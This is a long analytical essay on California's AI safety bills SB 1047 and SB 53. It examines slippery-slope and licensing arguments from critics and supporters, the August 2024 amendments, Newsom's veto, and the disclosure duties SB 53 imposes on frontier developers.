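No version of SB 1047 between February and July required government permission to train or release a model. The June version came closest. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before releasing a covered model. Because the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, an auditor could have held up a release by refusing to sign. In the same document, the Assembly committee insisted that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". That was literally true,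 because the auditors would be private and a developer could presumably hire a different one.

Still, people who feared licensing had better grounds in June than the Chamber of Progress had in March. In about ten weeks, while the bill was pending, an optional certificate had become a condition of release. A modest bill can grow stricter in committee as well as through later laws.

### Chilson's comparison

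Neil Chilson made the fullest case for reading the two bills together in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason. He started with effective altruism, a movement that tries to spend charitable money where it does the most good. One faction counts future lives about as heavily as present ones, so it will go to great lengths to reduce even a small risk of human extinction, and it sees such a risk in AI. Chilson cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's stated aim of shutting down frontier AI development worldwide.

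Chilson argued that extremists rarely propose legislation that shows how far they would go, but that these two bills did. Both had close ties to effective altruist money and organizations. Chilson called the RAAIA "shocking in its authoritarianism" and said that SB 1047, though milder in language, could have "a similarly authoritarian effect" because its drafters had hidden the power in vague words such as "reasonable". Chilson thought the "deceptively milder" wording partly explained why the bill had passed the state Senate.

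Chilson denied that SB 1047 was mild and used the RAAIA as evidence of what the bill's backers really wanted, so the case depends heavily on what SB 1047 would have allowed officials to do. This differs slightly from the foot-in-the-door argument, which allows that a bill may be as mild as it looks.

| Chilson's evidence | Claim it bears on | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a worldwide shutdown | Intention | True of the institute, which was neither a sponsor nor a registered supporter of SB 1047 in June |
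| Effective altruist funders and groups stand behind both bills | Intention | Largely true, but weak evidence of a shared plan |
| The RAAIA contains permits and emergency powers | Intention | True, and good evidence about the Center for AI Policy only |
| The Division would set the threshold for coverage | Text | True of computing power after the June amendments, false of cost |
| The Division could attach conditions to research or block it | Text | False |
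| Cloud providers would need a "kill switch" | Text | True |
| The governor would gain emergency authority | Text | False; the Division would only advise on existing powers |
| Vague wording leaves the law open to expansion | Text | Partly true, though courts would have the last word on "reasonable" |
| Mild wording helped SB 1047 pass the Senate | None of the three | Plausible, but it concerns this bill's passage, not what would follow |

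Chilson's article contains no argument or evidence about whether enacting SB 1047 would make a law like the RAAIA more likely.

Chilson's most serious mistake concerns the Division's power over research. Chilson wrote that the Division could impose custom conditions on a proposal it disliked or block the project, and could later punish a company for a plan it had approved. SB 1047 had no process for approving proposals. Chilson's description fits the RAAIA, whose judges could have refused a permit or attached conditions, and reading the two bills together led to the mistake. Chilson also expected the Division's staff to share the drafters' fears. The June amendments put the Division under a five-member board, with seats for the AI industry, open-source developers and academia.

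Chilson's claims about the RAAIA were better supported. The draft made its rules easier to tighten than to loosen, and it allowed officials to seize equipment and halt an industry. Green-Lowe, who had written and edited the draft, disputed three of Chilson's other descriptions in a reply dated 8 July.

The first concerned weather forecasting, which Chilson had listed among the systems the new agency would govern. Green-Lowe answered that the draft explicitly exempted such models. This is right in substance, although their developers might have had to file a short form to claim the exemption.

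Chilson had also written that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe called this false, replying that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to avoid disadvantaging them. Chilson had treated one of the criteria for a deployment permit as an absolute duty, but Green-Lowe's reply does not really answer the objection, because tracing users would still have been a real obstacle for open models.

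Chilson and Green-Lowe also disagreed about how long the agency's head could shut down the frontier AI industry without the president's approval. Chilson said six months and Green-Lowe said two. Green-Lowe is the better authority on the draft, but even by that account, an appointed official could have stopped a whole industry for two months without the president.

### Who wrote SB 1047

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is often an outside group that helps write it and lobbies for it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. SB 1047 had three sponsors, and Eric He reported how they divided the work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risks, had the most input into the regulations. Economic Security California worked mostly on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Encode Justice,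 a youth coalition, lobbied legislators.

Chilson was therefore right that a safety group played a large part in shaping the bill, and *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. According to anonymous supporters cited by the blog Astral Codex Ten, much of the bill's detail came from its three sponsors. The blog described Economic Security California's parent organization as an ordinary progressive group whose wish list the bill's backers had combined with their own, and a coalition like that has no single long-term plan.

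There is no sign that the Center for AI Policy had any part in SB 1047. The group is not among the sponsors or the roughly 40 supporters registered with the Assembly committee by June. Wiener's outline came out about six months before the RAAIA. People in a small field may well have traded ideas, but the dates make it unlikely that anyone wrote the bill by trimming the published federal draft.

Chilson missed a better link between SB 1047 and licensing. The bill's registered supporters included Gladstone AI, the consultancy whose published plan for the State Department proposed interim safeguards first and a licensing agency after four years or more. The Assembly committee also quoted at length from the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs and, failing that, a government moratorium. The committee used the letter as background and did not endorse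 a moratorium, but an opponent could reasonably ask why the committee included it.

Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, defended the bill as a way to make existing practice permanent. He told Bloomberg, in remarks that Goldman quoted, that most companies already tested their models to comply with President Biden's executive order, and that the bill was "just making it so that it's law". A future administration could rescind an executive order, but not a state statute. Hendrycks did not call for licences or shutdowns in these remarks.

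It does not settle what Hendrycks would have supported later, though. In 2023 the center published a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and written protocols at a few companies seem unlikely to satisfy people who hold that view. Volokh's presumption against modest measures applies to cases like this, where the measure cannot plausibly achieve the movement's stated goals. But the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the same statement, so we can't tell which policy someone wants from their signature.

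Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Eric He that the bill's sponsors had considered also asking for rules on election interference and a right for individuals to sue, but had settled on the biggest harms "in a politically reasonable way". Gandhi did not mention licensing.

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener 2024), dated 20 May, SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, wrote that "major voices in the AI space" had promoted automatic liability for damage, a licence before release, and a right for any member of the public to sue. He said he had personally rejected all three as too harsh. The RAAIA contained versions of all three, but Wiener did not name it or say whose ideas these were. He may have had other proposals in mind, since Sam Altman had been asking for licences a year earlier. The letter confirms that influential people wanted a licensing regime, and it is direct evidence that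 Wiener did not want one in SB 1047.

### Wiener's answers to a16z and Y Combinator

By early summer the bill's loudest opponents were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. On 1 July Wiener sent them *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), which repeated that developers would need no permission or licence from the government to train or release a model. In September, Brookings, in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), listed four provisions that opponents had misdescribed, none of which concerned licensing: the level of confidence in safety that the bill required, the meaning of perjury, the reach of the "kill switch" and the range of developers covered.

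Perjury was the bill's only criminal penalty. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and Brookings agreed, adding that prosecutors rarely charge it. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* described the risk more accurately, as jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency. Chamber of Progress's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* noted a maximum sentence of four years. Opponents were right that the bill made some conduct a crime, but a bad prediction alone would not have been perjury.

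Critics also said that developers would have to prove their models safe. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. But by June the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. The criticism was stronger against the April text, which required a developer to reasonably exclude even the possibility that a model would come close to a hazardous capability.

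Brookings found the record on the kill switch more ambiguous. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued that the provision would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener wrote in the July letter to the two firms that the duty had always been meant to cover only models in the developer's control. The June amendments set that limit for copies and modified versions, but they also applied the duty to "a covered model" without qualification. Brookings thought earlier versions had been clear on this point, but the April definition was not, because it covered copies on any computer in the possession of "a person", without specifying the developer. Li's fear had some basis in the text, although Wiener never intended that result and the legislature later ruled it out.

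Brookings considered the claim that SB 1047 would burden small startups perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation. The $100 million floor does rule out nearly all of them. But the April version had no such floor, and critics such as the newsletter From the New World pointed out that cheaper computing would bring more companies over a fixed threshold every year. The June rule on fine-tuning had no dollar figure either. It applied only to very large amounts of further training on a model already covered, but the Division could have lowered that threshold from 2027.

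That power over thresholds is the strongest support in the bill for the text claim. Wiener did not dispute it, and in the July letter he presented it as a strength because a flexible threshold could adapt as people learned more about AI risk. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, considered the provision dangerous and told Goldman that "Rules can change overnight". The June text did limit how the Division could use it. New thresholds had to reflect scientific evidence and accepted standards, and to single out the models that posed the greatest risk. The Division could also have raised the thresholds, though nothing required it to, and changing them could not have created a permit requirement.

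Wiener's own account of the bill's enforcement section was inaccurate in one respect, which gave opponents who distrusted it good reason to read the section themselves. Wiener told the two firms in his July letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to test its model or reduce the risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill then in print allowed suits for violations before any harm, with civil penalties, and Wiener's letter of 20 May had mentioned orders to stop a release in the face of an imminent threat. Brookings described the later removal of the power to sue before harm as the most significant amendment to the bill.

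In its reply of 2 August, a16z (2024) told Wiener, the bill's author, that it was confident he intended to protect Californians, which it called "a laudable goal", but objected that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. One of the bill's strongest opponents thus did not argue, at least to Wiener, that SB 1047 concealed a plan for something harsher.

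## Summer 2024: the argument that a small regulator grows

Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued against SB 1047 by asking what politicians and interest groups would do with the new regulator once it existed. He raised the question in June 2024 in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Unlike Neil Chilson, who saw harsh aims behind mild wording, Ball was willing to suppose that the bill's backers meant what they said, and his argument did not depend on their having hidden motives.

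He was writing about any agency that regulates AI models themselves rather than how people use them. He used SB 1047 as his example because it was the bill of that kind closest to becoming law. He thought such an agency "almost guarantees" that government will block or hinder many beneficial uses of AI in the long term.

Ball assumed that AI would probably threaten the incomes of politically influential groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, over the next 10 to 20 years. He also assumed that regulators feel pressure from those groups, or from politicians who answer to them. Few people would reject either assumption, so the argument depends mostly on its later steps.

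### From the filing cabinet to the courtroom

Ball asked readers to imagine working at SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. If people start using AI to build weapons or take down water plants, the FBI will investigate rather than leave it to a small office in California, and the attorney general will bring any lawsuits. If no such disasters happen, the staff have even less to do. They can't approve or reject models, so on paper they only receive and file documents. But Ball argued that employees of a new agency want to prove its worth, so they will look for something to police.

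Meanwhile, parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, or move them to private schools that use AI to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and then staff. The teachers' unions, among the most powerful political groups in California, treat this as an emergency. The Division doesn't regulate schools, but it probably regulates the models teaching children, because Ball expected large general models to beat specialized ones. Legislators and unions ask whether those models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens when a child asks how to make a bomb. The Division has no authority over most of this, but it has the experts, and the people asking can influence its budget.

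In this scenario, an official reexamines the developers' safety certifications. Experts disagree about good safety practice, so it is easy to doubt whether a company has given "reasonable assurance" that its model is safe. A stern letter follows, then perhaps a subpoena for internal records, then a lawsuit. Whatever the judge decides, grateful legislators give the Division more staff and wider authority in the next session.

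If the teaching model is a fine-tuned version of a frontier model, the Division could regulate it more easily. The June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so Ball saw no reason why the Division could not lower the compute threshold far enough to cover almost any model used in education or legal services.

Ball did not use Eugene Volokh's vocabulary, but most of the steps match a mechanism in Volokh's study of slippery slopes.

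| Step in Ball's story | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| A new agency with little to do looks for dangers to police | Political power: the law creates officials who gain from its growth |
| Unions and legislators bring the agency their complaint | Lower cost: pressing an existing agency is easier than passing a new law |
| Officials question a safety certification, then subpoena or sue | Lower cost: the legal tools already exist |
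| Legislators reward the agency with staff and authority | Tolerance of small changes: a bigger budget for an existing office attracts little attention |
| The agency lowers the threshold for fine-tuned models | None needed, because the statute already grants the power |

The last step is a text claim, which anyone can check against the bill. The others are predictions about behaviour.

Most people who make the foot-in-the-door argument predict licences or shutdowns, which some safety advocates want. Ball instead predicted that control would spread into schools and law offices, for the benefit of groups that care little about catastrophic risk. Safety advocates would not have wanted that result, so their sincerity does not rebut his argument.

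The lawsuit is a weak step in Ball's argument. SB 1047 was about mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, and a complaint about the curriculum falls far short of that, so a judge would probably dismiss it. His argument could hold even if the case were lost, since a subpoena is itself a burden and the reward comes from legislators. He also overstated the Division's freedom when he wrote that it could change the fine-tuning threshold "at will". The June text limited how the Division could set thresholds, so a company could have challenged one aimed at tutoring software.

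Ball gave no example of a regulator that had gone through these steps, and "almost guarantees" is much stronger than one hypothetical can support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, so the whole chain has about a 17% chance. But Ball told readers to replace the teachers with any entrenched group they liked. With five such groups whose fights were independent, the chance that at least one chain runs to the end would be about 60%. The fights would not be fully independent, because the same agency and legislature are involved in all of them, so the chance would be lower. His argument is more persuasive as a claim about many industries over many years than as a story about schools.

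### What Ball's readers replied

One reader of Hyperdimensional objected that slopes "can often slip both ways". Teachers' unions have influence in California, but so does the technology industry, which can hire lobbyists, give to campaigns and threaten to leave. The industry could keep the Division from doing anything.

Ball answered that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to anyone who distributed a model in the state. Otherwise he largely agreed. Under the version then in print, AI companies would pay for the Division's staff, so he thought it quite likely that the companies would end up steering their own regulator, a risk he called equally serious. This concession weakens his original story. An agency under the companies' influence might hinder their smaller rivals, but it would be unlikely to attack their sales to schools on behalf of a union. Each risk makes the other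 less likely, so a critic can't simply add them together.

Another reader shared Ball's concerns but concluded that a minimal law now might prevent a worse one later. If a scandal broke, such as a teacher using AI to cover up abuse, an existing Division would bend a little to look active. Without the Division, politicians would write a new law in the middle of a moral panic, and that law would probably be broader and worse, with the same bad incentives.

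Ball called this a reasonable concern but thought there were much cheaper ways to deal with it than a permanent agency. The reader was not hopeful, since new media have regularly set off panics and calls for restrictions, and the reader thought the First Amendment had mostly prevented such restrictions in the past. Neither side had data, but Jason Green-Lowe's later account of the Center for AI Policy's strategy gives the reader some support, because the group was keeping strict legislation ready for a crisis whether or not a modest law came first.

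The two positions are compatible. Ball told another reader that if catastrophic risks appeared, government would probably give new powers to a federal agency anyway. He worried about a future in which the risks never appear and a state office has to justify itself. The bill's overall effect would then depend on how likely scandals are, as in the earlier invented figures for accidents.

Other readers questioned whether the outcome was so bad. A supporter of SB 1047 accepted the whole scenario and considered it a reasonable tradeoff for protection against catastrophe. Ball replied that there was little he could say to someone with that view, but that many people, including Scott Wiener, seemed to think the bill had very few downsides. Another reader asked why it was illegitimate to want to know whether an AI teacher was biased or followed the curriculum. Someone who wants the state to supervise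 AI schooling could agree with every step of Ball's causal chain and welcome the result.

When a reader asked how to avoid this dynamic, Ball recommended narrow interventions by the attorney general or other law enforcers. He saw the trouble with SB 1047 as "creating people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day", an objection specific enough for Wiener to act on.

### Does the objection defeat every AI law?

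Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years of leave at OpenAI, supported the bill after it had passed the Assembly. His *In Support of SB 1047* describes the only version of the opposition that he could see making sense for technology leaders, which is that the bill was a stalking horse. On this view its contents are irrelevant, because once lawmakers accept that people worried about AI catastrophes deserve a hearing, those people will "take a mile rather than an inch" and destroy the industry.

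Aaronson replied that the same argument would work against any AI regulation. Anyone who relies on it must therefore either deny that building machines with humanlike intelligence is risky or oppose government intervention on principle.

This is a good reply to critics of the backers' motives. If the contents of a bill don't matter, the objection applies just as well to a law protecting whistleblowers, which few people want to oppose. But the reply does not refute the objection, because somebody could accept that consequence and oppose every AI law. Aaronson also did not consider a middle position, in which every bill makes harsher ones a little more likely but some raise the odds much more than others.

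Aaronson's reply is less effective against Ball's argument, which depends on what is in the bill. Most of the story about the schools would not happen without the bill's dedicated staff, movable threshold and vague standard for certifications. Ball also fits neither of Aaronson's descriptions, since he took the risks seriously and was willing to let the attorney general act against specific harms.

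The reply is a valid objection to the breadth of Ball's conclusion, which he applied to every regulator of AI models, however well written the law. His two assumptions would hold for almost any agency overseeing a technology that threatens established trades, so he needs a reason why AI is different. He offered one when a reader mentioned CEQA, the environmental law that OpenAI would cite against SB 53 a year later. Ball wrote that the more general-purpose a thing is, the worse these problems can be if lawmakers get the structure wrong.

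A commenter on Aaronson's blog proposed a narrower slippery-slope argument that would leave room for later laws. The commenter argued that the dangerous step is regulating a technology before it has done significant harm, as if lawmakers had regulated the first car makers before anyone had died in an accident. Aaronson answered that programmers were already using language models to write working code, which could soon be running dams and power stations. He added that people who think AI is harmless should not mind liability that matters only after harm occurs. Another commenter pointed out that the bill also required safety plans in advance.

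Some supporters saw SB 1047 as a first step. One commenter expected it to be flawed but wanted it passed "so that the next iteration can build upon it". Aaronson agreed that the legislature could always pass a better bill later. A better bill need not be stricter, but an opponent could fairly cite the exchange as evidence that some people valued SB 1047 partly for what might follow.

### The August amendments

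In mid-August, Wiener accepted a large set of amendments, many of them similar to what Anthropic had suggested. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin had an interest in presenting them favorably, but the text that the California Legislature passed two weeks later matches his list on the main points.

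The most important change for Ball's argument was the end of the Frontier Model Division. Developers would publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and send them to the attorney general. The existing Government Operations Agency would take over three of the Division's duties: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board of Frontier Models would grow from five members to nine and would have to approve the agency's rules.

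This was close to what Ball had recommended. An attorney general already has plenty of other work and doesn't need to create more. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had read the amended bill in full for his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), called the prediction that the Division would overregulate "moot", though he acknowledged that rules always carry some risk of expanding over time.

The change did less to address political pressure. California's attorney general is an elected politician. The final text required board members to be free of outside influence and take instructions from nobody, but it also let whoever appointed a member dismiss that member at any time. A governor under pressure from a union could have replaced the five members the governor appoints, a majority of the board.

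The amendments also set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. Anyone who spent less than that fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties as its developer. This removed the shortcut in Ball's story, since hardly anyone adapting a model for schools would spend so much. The Government Operations Agency could still change the compute thresholds every year, but a model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost floor. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, as Mowshowitz was confident they would by 2027, lowering the compute threshold would bring in no new models. In practice, the agency could only have narrowed the law's coverage, by raising the threshold.

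The standard of care changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. The final text listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan and how it compared with those of similar companies. Officials would have found the new standard harder to use as a pretext, because judges have long experience with reasonable care. The bill was still somewhat vague. Ball said after the veto that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such fast-advancing models, and the definition of critical harm still ended with "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

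Wiener also dropped criminal liability for perjury, so the bill created no new crimes. This answered critics who had warned of prison, but Ball's scenario had never involved prison. A less famous amendment, which mattered more to Ball, let the attorney general seek civil penalties against a developer only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general might still win an injunction over a doubtful safety plan alone, but not a fine of 10% of the cost of training. The bill also no longer named full shutdown and deletion as remedies, although a court could order any other relief it considered appropriate.

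The final text made the rules for auditors stricter. The Government Operations Agency would write binding regulations for them, whereas the Division would only have issued guidance, and developers would need an audit every year from 2026. This would have guaranteed auditing firms a steady income and given them a reason to lobby for more. But the final text dropped the June version's requirement for an auditor's certificate before release, which had been its most licence-like feature. A developer could release a model and file its statement of compliance up to 30 days later.

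### Did the Division survive under another name?

In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in his newsletter From the New World, Brian Chau admitted that the bill had improved, most of all on criminal liability. But he thought Wiener had held back basic changes until August to shape the public story, and he accused the sponsors of deception over the Division. In his account, they had renamed it the Board of Frontier Models and then advertised its elimination, although it was gone "in name only".

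The change eliminated the Division's staff and its role as the recipient of developers' paperwork. It wasn't a renaming, because the bill already included both the Division and a new Board of Frontier Models. In July, the law firm Orrick (2024) had described the Division as an office working under the Board.

Chau was right that important powers survived, since the state would still have set thresholds, issued safety guidance and written rules for auditors. The Board would also have had an executive officer and dealt only with frontier models, so it could still have become a smaller version of the underemployed agency Ball described.

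The regulator was most likely to grow by issuing guidance. In the comments on Mowshowitz's guide, a critic imagined Governor Gavin Newsom seeing an offensive AI-generated image and ordering the attorney general to shut down the model behind it. Mowshowitz was confident that the courts would hold the state to the bill's text, and offered to bet on it. The critic instead proposed betting that the Board would issue guidance on misinformation and deceptive images. Mowshowitz called this a much weaker claim because developers would not have to follow the guidance.

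Companies would still have had to consider the official advice, and one that ignored it might have looked careless in court. This would have put mild pressure on them to follow it. No amendment could have stopped a later legislature from strengthening the requirement, as is true of any statute.

The August changes also count against the idea that AI bills only grow. SB 1047 had become stricter on audits by June, but in August it lost its regulator, its criminal penalty and most of its power to punish developers before harm occurred. Ball later complained that Wiener's coalition had refused to change core provisions until the very end, but credited it with listening then. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) reported that some advocates considered the result a watered-down compromise. It also reported that Wiener would have welcomed a strong federal law that preempted SB 1047, which is hard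 to reconcile with a plan to expand California's control step by step.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the vote as 49 to 15, while Aaronson gave it as 48 to 16. The Senate agreed to the amended version the next day by 29 to 9, according to Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In May only one senator had voted against a much stricter text. Opposition had grown while the bill shrank, so legislators were not responding only to its contents. Google, Meta and OpenAI had campaigned against it over the summer, and prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, had opposed it. Anthropic gave the final version measured support.

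Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

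Newsom did not make the foot-in-the-door argument. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models in his opening lines without objecting to it, and he did not suggest that the bill would lead to licensing or that its regulator would grow. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and thought that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He gave SB 1047's opponents the result they wanted, but he was asking for regulation with a wider reach.

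In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast discussion that included Ball, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out that Newsom seemed worried about innovation, yet most of his criticisms implied that the bill should have gone further. Ball agreed that the veto message was confusing but thought Newsom had a point about thresholds. OpenAI's o1 models, released two weeks before the veto, got better results by using more computing power on each answer. They led several benchmarks but had probably not needed enough training compute for SB 1047 to cover them.

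Newsom might have had reasons he did not give, so his veto message is good evidence only of the case he wanted to make in public. He made that case without needing a slippery-slope argument. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations."

The veto did not stop AI regulation in California. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills from that session by his own count, as Ball reported it, or 19 according to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM. He also appointed a committee of experts to advise him on regulation, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Ball feared that the state would now write rules for every use of AI, from dentistry to plumbing, and thought that rules written just to be proactive would probably do more harm than good.

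Ball also saw a political danger. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto, he quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had asked on X whether people worried about AI catastrophe should now join with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to support one much larger bill. Such a coalition had already begun to form. Encode Justice, one of SB 1047's sponsors, had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union to support the bill, including some who dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk.

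This is Volokh's warning that blocking a modest measure can help bring about a harsher one. It is also awkward for Ball's June argument, in which unions gained power over AI because they had an agency to pressure. They might now gain that power because safety advocates had failed to get their bill and needed allies. If organized professions are going to fight AI anyway, as Ball assumed, defeating one regulator only changes where they fight it.

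Ball urged the advocates to split SB 1047 into smaller parts instead, and suggested starting with audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. On the podcast, he said that the companies knew far more than the outsiders arguing about where AI was heading, and that government should try to narrow that gap before it wrote rules on how to build models. He called one of the August changes, which required frontier developers to publish their safety plans, "just a good idea in general for the industry".

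## 2025: California's disclosure law, SB 53

After the veto, Scott Wiener introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in early 2025. It kept the two least disputed parts of SB 1047, which were protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a proposed public computing cluster called CalCompute. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview recorded after the bill became law, Wiener recalled saying that he would consider adding to it once the governor's expert group had reported. The state Senate passed this smaller version in May by 37 votes to 0.

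### The case for disclosure first

Governor Newsom had asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead the group. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took no position on any bill.

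Bommasani and colleagues argued that government should begin by making companies publish information, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else and share little of what they know. On a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31% for measures to reduce risks and 15% for the effects of models once people use them. As a warning, the paper cited cigarette makers, who told the public that the science was unsettled even though their own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. AI companies already have much of the information a disclosure law would ask for, so publishing it would be a small burden.

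This argument offers some evidence that disclosure is a first step. Bommasani and colleagues treated transparency as a means to other ends, often insufficient without outside checks. They wrote that seeing developers' safety practices helps clarify whether "further policy interventions are required". This openly allows for a second law but makes it depend on what the disclosures show, and they might show that companies are managing the risks well enough. They also thought that existing agencies might be able to act on incident reports without new powers over AI.

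Both sides could quote their argument that early choices create "enduring path dependencies", which constrain later choices. Their example was the internet, whose designers wrote its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. The weaknesses it exposed persisted as the network grew.

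A supporter of SB 53 could conclude that California should act while the rules were still easy to shape, which is the lesson Bommasani and colleagues drew. An opponent could reply that a badly designed first law would last just as long. Neither argument shows that disclosure leads to licensing, because the internet's flaws lasted as a result of technical standards and government inaction, not a modest first step.

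The same document's histories of cigarettes and seat belts are more relevant. The first federal cigarette rule, in 1966, required a single line on the packet warning that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for that line in place of stronger warnings, and weak federal rules then preempted tougher state ones, so a mild disclosure law helped block stricter control. The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968. In a 1984 poll, 65% of Americans opposed mandatory seat belt laws, which few people question today. The rule about equipment came before the stricter rule about behaviour, but the order alone doesn't prove that one caused the other.

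### How the bill grew and shrank

On 9 July, about three weeks after the experts reported, Wiener expanded SB 53 into "a broader effort to boost transparency", as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Encode AI, the youth group that had sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, sponsored the new bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project (Encode AI, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had done the most to shape SB 1047's rules, did not sponsor SB 53.

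The bill soon became stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly independent audits from 2030 and a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut its model down. From 2027, the attorney general would also have been able to redefine by regulation which large developers the law covered, but adding companies with fewer resources or well behind the frontier would have required a new statute.

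Amendments in early September removed most of this. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, they cut the audits, the attorney general's power over definitions, and whistleblower protection for contractors, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies would send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing their assessments. Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that the final round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

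An opponent could cite that summer as an example of the foot-in-the-door argument. No senator had voted against a whistleblower bill, and four months later it returned with provisions on safety plans, incident reports and fines. But Wiener had said in advance that the bill might expand, and the senators had to vote again on the larger version, which they passed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The first vote made the second more convenient, because Wiener already had a bill moving through the legislature, but it did not commit anyone to passing the larger version. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047.

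### What the law requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, companies that cross the 10^26 threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | Assess the model, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report summarizing risk assessments |
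| Regulator | New Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency | No new regulator; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue over harm caused by breaking the safety duties | None for harm as such; only for breaking the disclosure rules or the developer's own framework |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Shutdown capability | Required for models in the developer's control | Not required |
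| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Who may change the definitions | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval, for compute thresholds | The legislature |

SB 53 is strictly a transparency bill. A large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model, but no official judges that description or can block the release. The bill's firmest requirement is that developers follow their published frameworks, but a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The main deterrent to dropping an inconvenient promise is therefore bad publicity.

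Developers also have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general may sue for it. Some summaries of the law instead give the $10 million figure from the summer draft. The penalty section names only large frontier developers. Smaller companies that cross the compute threshold must publish some basic facts about each model and report incidents, but the section sets no fine for them.

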